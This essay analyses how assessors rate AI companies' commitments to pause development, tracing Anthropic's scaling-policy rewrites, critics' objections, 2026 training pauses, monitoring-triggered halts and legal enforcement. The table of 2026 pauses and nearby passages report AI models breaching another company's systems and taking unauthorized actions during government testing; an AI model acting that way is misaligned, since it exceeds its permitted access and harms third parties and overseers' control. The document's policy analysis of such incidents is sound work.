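Anthropic has since revised the framework four times. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. According to the change log, Anthropic added this sentence in version 3.1, an update it describes as mostly clarification. That description is fair, because version 3.0 didn't forbid a pause and the new sentence doesn't require one. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

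The revisions to the definition of "highly capable" may matter more. In version 3.4, one way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research as a plausible cause. If AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it equally, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic says it revised the definition because the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has "proven difficult to operationalize." Since the main delay commitments apply only to highly capable models, the new definition changes when a halt could begin. An assessor who searched the new text for the word "pause" would miss this change.

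The first test of the new rules came in November 2026. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold for AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, and a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Reaching the threshold does not itself require a halt under version 3.4, because Anthropic must also be clearly ahead or have strong evidence that its competitors are safe. (Anthropic did delay training its next model, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that month.)

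### How the assessors recorded the changes

SaferAI's method is the best suited to assessing rewritten promises. Stelling and colleagues score every framework against the same 65 criteria and keep the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores. When a company revises its framework, they can compare the old and new wording and see how the score for each criterion changes. They conclude that some commitments weakened over time "without clear justification."

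The assessments also explain why weakening is hard to see. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", it can accept more risk without editing a word, whereas people would notice if it raised a published numerical tolerance. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, so outsiders can usually compare only the wording.

SaferAI's study dates from 2025, when version 2.2 was Anthropic's current framework. The study gave Anthropic 34 percent, the highest score of the twelve companies it covered. That score includes credit for a promise that the company has since withdrawn, and it is not a rating of version 3.

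If SaferAI rescored the company, its score on the hold criterion would almost certainly fall, but its overall score might not. SaferAI's four dimensions appear to count equally, because the best scores that any company achieved in each of them average 51 percent, which is also the overall score the study calculates for a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion. The hold criterion is part of risk analysis, and points gained under governance for Version 3's regular risk reports and outside review of some of them could offset the points lost for the halt.

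The AI Safety Index, which covered Anthropic's framework up to version 3.3, also raised the company's grade despite the weaker promise. In the same edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger thresholds, and that some of them cited conditions that depended on competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally.

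The finding puts four quite different changes in one sentence, and the evidence behind it is uneven.

- **Anthropic.** The evidence is strongest here, because the old promise and its replacement are both explicit. The institute advises the company to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments."
- **Google DeepMind.** The institute advises it to reverse its "backsliding," and the disappearance of the hold from the passage METR quotes supports this. But the earlier versions had never firmly promised one.
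- **OpenAI.** The grading sheets quote its conditional promise to "halt further development," so "weakened" fits better than "voided." The institute's main request is that OpenAI's leadership lose the power to override its safety advisers.
- **Meta.** This is the least clear case. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework and asks for measurable thresholds and audits, but its key recommendations don't include restoring a promise to pause.

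Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, which is a reason to treat "undermined" as their opinion. But anyone can check whether Anthropic removed the promise by comparing the two texts, regardless of the reviewers' views.

METR keeps earlier editions of its survey available, so readers can trace a clause from one edition to the next. But if METR applied its present-or-absent test to version 3 of Anthropic's framework, Anthropic might keep both of its marks, because the appendix still contains the words "we will delay AI development and deployment."

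### Anthropic's defense

When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old framework had partly worked but that three things had gone wrong. It said the framework had pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company could still take precautions, but it had a weak case for asking governments or rivals to do the same.

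Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the framework's purpose.

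The announcement never uses the word "pause" and is less direct than the framework's introduction about what the company gave up. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it had removed the pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, also argued in a February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the old framework created the wrong incentives. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that declaring a model had crossed a higher threshold would have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare it, and the public could have received a misleading picture of the risk.

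If a positive test result would stop the next training run for a year at the company that built Wren, the staff who interpret the test would be under pressure to find that the novices didn't do much better. They wouldn't have to lie, because the results are usually unclear enough to support either reading.

Anthropic's record gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on judgments more subjective than the company liked. Nine months later, under rules that required no automatic halt, it declared the revised threshold met based on expectations alone. One case can't show that the new incentives caused this change, however.

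The release of Claude Opus 4 is evidence to the contrary. Anthropic made a cautious decision under the old rules, even though it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. But the protections were ready and affordable. The incentive problem is more serious when they aren't, which is also when a halt commitment is supposed to take effect.

### What the critics replied

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counted a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among those that had been abandoned. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the framework bound the company "to a mast," as Ulysses was bound so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Another commenter thought people had expected adjustments as the company learned more, but not the removal of the if-then rule itself. This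 commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions.

Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he had always regarded the first framework as an initial attempt and expected major changes. He was surprised at how few critics could specify who had promised what. He had earlier written about voluntary commitments as a route to regulation, and had suggested escape clauses for a company whose rivals did not follow the same rules.

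The texts don't fully support either side on this last point. The change log for version 2.0, from October 2024, described "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, so critics had good reason to believe that a promise existed. But version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the critics overstate the old promise when they call it unconditional, and Anthropic does too when it says in version 3.0 that the previous framework applied "without regard to" what other developers did.

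That clause weakens the case for the rewrite. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and invoked the exception if a reckless competitor appeared, which by its own account had not yet happened. But the exception would not have helped with safeguards that no company can build alone, or removed the incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed.

A more basic objection is that a company can't commit itself to anything it is free to rewrite. One commenter argued that the condition that really mattered was always whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. A defender of the old framework replied that its conditions for pausing were clear in the text, and that whether they might later change was a separate matter. Both are right, because an assessor can grade a clause's clarity from the text, but how long the clause will last depends on who can amend it.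 Under version 3, the chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The next promise would be harder to withdraw if changes required the trust's consent, or if a weaker rule took effect only after several months' notice.

Critics also disputed the claim that the political climate left no choice. One commenter wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, since developers help create the political will they say is missing. Karnofsky feared "overreaching" could be damaging and thought the failure of conditional rules to win support was an even worse sign for those who wanted an immediate pause.

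The dispute was still going in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, listed the rewrite among his complaints about the company. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had created a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework," with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both the rewrite and the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. The second complaint matters to assessors because Anthropic uses separate documents to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53, so assessors may be grading a different document from the one regulators enforce.

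### Correction or retreat?

A score can show that a company weakened a promise, but not whether it had a good reason. To judge that, an assessor needs the old and new wording, the date of the change and the company's explanation. A change log can provide all of these, and Anthropic's log shows how useful they are.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval produced rushed tests that might underestimate a model's abilities. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that the company had missed a deadline and then doubled it. The explanation is plausible, and because Anthropic published it, outsiders can check whether the later tests were better.

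The May 2025 revision is harder to classify because a log can show its timing but can't establish the motive. Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is a real argument about risk, but the change also made the standard easier to meet, and it took effect eight days before Anthropic first released a model under that standard.

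The entry for version 3.0 is the least informative. Its two sentences describe the update as a "comprehensive rewrite" and link to the announcement. Anthropic's policy page offers a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for version 2.2 and for each version from 3.1 on, but none for version 3.0, so readers have to reconstruct the largest change themselves. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could have listed the promises it was dropping, as it did in 2024. The framework itself requires the company to record the differences in the log.

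Anthropic keeps better records of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording, target date and outcome of each former goal. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find weaknesses in the company's filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty program. The entry shows a target of January 2027, completion on 6 October 2026 and removal from the list two weeks later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to the framework since the previous report, covering revised thresholds, redactions and review procedures.

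The same format would suit halt commitments. An entry could give the withdrawn promise in full, the evidence that has changed since the company made it, and whatever now serves the same purpose. Version 3.0 would do reasonably well on the evidence, since Anthropic explains at length what it learned about thresholds and security. It would do worse on the replacement, because risk reports and outside review may reveal a danger sooner but don't oblige the company to stop.

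## Do the ratings show whether a company would stop?

The ratings show what a company has promised, which is only weak evidence of what it would do. No halt clause in a safety framework is publicly known to have stopped a company. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training in 2026, but public accounts describe these pauses as decisions made at the time, not as the result of rules the companies had already written.

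### What assessors can't see in the text

Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks without checking whether the companies did what they had written. They acknowledge that their scores may be too high for companies that don't follow through and too low for companies with strong unpublished practices. Their example of a company not following through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports how it tested a model and what the tests found.

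The missing card left outsiders with less evidence for judging whether a halt was due, though it doesn't show that xAI ignored one. To check a halt clause, outsiders need to know what the company's tests found and which safeguards were working on the release date. If a company publishes neither, it can break a firm commitment without anyone outside noticing.

Suppose the developer of Wren, the invented model from earlier, postpones its launch by two months. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer delayed because of the framework or because the product wasn't finished. If Wren launches on time, they can't tell whether it was below the threshold or the developer read an ambiguous test in its own favor. To tell in either case, they would need the test results, the date the developer received them and the state of the safeguards on that day.

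SaferAI's governance criteria are more relevant to whether a company would stop, because they cover who could order a halt and who would notice if nobody did. Most companies scored badly on them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and only Anthropic, with 75 percent, described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on internal audit. But these scores are also based on the text of the frameworks, and a company may have capable auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

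Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. Regulators can't verify discretionary language, and nobody can assess a promised safeguard until the company specifies it.

### The White House commitments

Researchers have studied whether AI companies keep other kinds of voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report vulnerabilities, labeling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on problems such as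 climate change.

Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

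The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven scored zero.

The result on model weights is the most relevant to halts, because some frameworks require a company to halt development when it can't secure its weights. It's also one of the hardest to interpret, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their defenses, and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. A zero means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence, so it doesn't establish that a company broke its promise.

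The study is only indirect evidence about halts, mainly because none of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything. A company can test its models, pay people who find bugs and fund safety research while still releasing every product on schedule. If it halted, it could lose months of revenue and its place among the leaders. A good record on the easier promises is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a company would accept those losses to keep its word.

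The study also relied on the companies' own publications and excluded press reports and leaks. Wang and colleagues considered this fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to disclose. But this made the findings on whether companies kept their promises depend on what the companies wrote about themselves. The study couldn't establish whether a commitment had changed a company's behavior or the company would have done the same things anyway.

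Wang and colleagues recommend that companies specify a commitment's goal and the evidence that would show they had met it. Few halt clauses specify that evidence. Microsoft, for instance, promises to pause if it can't "sufficiently mitigate" a risk, but the clause doesn't specify what Microsoft would publish to show that its mitigation was sufficient. Wang and colleagues also suggest that companies report on their progress six months after making a commitment. For halts, a report after each major release would be more useful, since the conditions for a halt may not arise for years.

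### The pauses of 2026

The table lists four halts that companies made public in 2026.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training | Two weeks | Its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government test |
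| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | To let safety and security measures keep up with development |

The summer pauses were responses to incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives a fuller account of both pauses but doesn't mention a framework clause. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at its Critical threshold, but Nolan doesn't report that any model had reached it.

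A halt clause should take effect before an accident, and outsiders should know from it what to expect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

OpenAI introduced a more predictable control after the breach. Its new monitoring tools alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model, and trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. This rule is more exact than most halt commitments because it has a trigger, an action and a deadline. But it works only if the tools detect the behavior, and it is internal, so an assessor who read only OpenAI's framework might never learn of it.

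Anthropic's November delay is the closest any company has publicly come to the kind of halt that frameworks describe. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January. Amodei added that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

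Anthropic almost certainly didn't delay training because of a clause in its framework, although the delay resembles the if-then rule in that the company set a standard, fell short of it and delayed training. The passage announcing the delay cites no such clause, and Amodei describes the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" first steps that it hopes to formalize over time. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its general promise to pause.

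The remaining delay clauses in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) don't fit the circumstances either, because they apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are demonstrably safe. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." It also would have been difficult to call every competitor safe a few months after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

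Both clauses also require a highly capable model. Anthropic may have met that requirement, since Zinner dates its declaration about the AI research threshold to 10 November. But Amodei's explanation of the delay doesn't mention the threshold.

The part of the framework that best matches the delay is Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its delay clauses don't cover. The delay is consistent with that statement, but starting training on time would have been too, if Anthropic had first considered a pause. Nobody could have predicted the delay from the framework or from a rating of it.

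Outsiders also had trouble judging how much the delay slowed Anthropic's work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on Anthropic's staff to speak up, since nobody outside can see the training schedule.

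### How much difference a halt makes

A real halt may have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but continued its other research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group considers that figure slightly too low.

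The group expects a larger effect from another step Anthropic announced at the same time, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic kept doing this while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, the forecasting model predicts a median delay of about two weeks in fully automating AI research and about four weeks in automating nearly all white-collar work. What a company stops therefore matters more than how long it stops. A survey that recorded only whether a company had a development halt would count the six-week delay but might miss the waiting period, because no one would naturally call it a halt.

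But the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure everything the delay could achieve. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. If six weeks of that work prevented a theft of the weights, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

### What the law adds

As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines depend mostly on what the company chose to write, whereas the EU's Code of Practice also sets criteria that a framework must meet. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU AI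 Office.

To punish a company for ignoring a halt clause, a regulator would have to show that the trigger had occurred and that the company had not done what it promised. Vague wording can make either step impossible:

- xAI wrote only that it "may" shut down a system, which gives a regulator no promise to enforce.
- Meta promised to stop if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. A regulator would have to show that no rival's model could do the same, which might mean testing models that belong to other companies.
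- Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" a pause. The minutes of one serious meeting might be enough to show that it had.

In principle, the fines give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since vague promises are easier to keep. But there is no good evidence yet that they have done so because of the fines. xAI replaced "would" with "may" before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its rewrite. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, about a million times the maximum fine of $1 million. A fine that small gives the largest developers little reason to weaken their wording or to halt.

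Bad publicity from a violation, or a private lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence, could hurt a company more than the fine. Companies may therefore still prefer to keep their most ambitious promises out of any document a regulator can enforce. Anthropic says it has separate compliance frameworks because its main framework uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the words, while laws such as SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds. That is a legitimate reason for separate documents, but a company could also use them to earn good ratings with one and limit its liability with another.

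A law could avoid the drafting problem by giving the decision to someone other than the company. Amodei proposes letting the US government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports the idea but expects disputed judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is still immature. A regulator would face the same uncertain test results as the companies, but it wouldn't lose revenue by acting on them.

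### Does a good score only reward good drafting?

A company can raise its score by rewriting its framework, without changing anything in its laboratories. SaferAI provides suggestions for improvement with every score. According to the study, a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score about three times the current median. A skilled policy team could write most of those practices into a framework in a few weeks, even if the engineers weren't ready to carry them out.

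The usual reply is that outsiders can check only public text. Anyone can compare a quotation with a score, but crediting a company for private practices means taking its word for them. Wang and colleagues also favor relying on public evidence. They accept that companies may have security or commercial reasons for secrecy, but argue that most could disclose more without harming their interests. Employees and journalists can also cite a written promise when a company breaks it.

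This is a good reason to grade the text, but it doesn't mean the grade predicts what a company will do. The events of 2026 provide a small test of that. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the table of pauses, also had the highest overall scores of the five companies whose SaferAI ratings appeared in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 index. The scores may reflect how seriously a company takes risk, but both companies were also dealing with embarrassing incidents, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Based on the hold criterion, which specifically covers halts, a reader would have expected Meta to pause, although Meta may have had less reason to.

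People with access to a company could provide better evidence. Amodei wants developers to give embedded evaluators, who are outside experts, roughly the same access as employees so they can check whether safety practices are adequate and work as described. Anthropic has begun working with some. Its framework also promises a third-party review about once a year, but this covers procedure, not outcomes. The reviewer could find that Anthropic had prepared and approved its risk report correctly and never assess whether the risks called for a halt.

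Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the framework anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections matter because the same officer approves development decisions and interprets the framework. If that officer decided that a delay clause didn't apply, an employee or an embedded evaluator might be the only person in a position to disagree, and the public would find out only if that person were free to say so.
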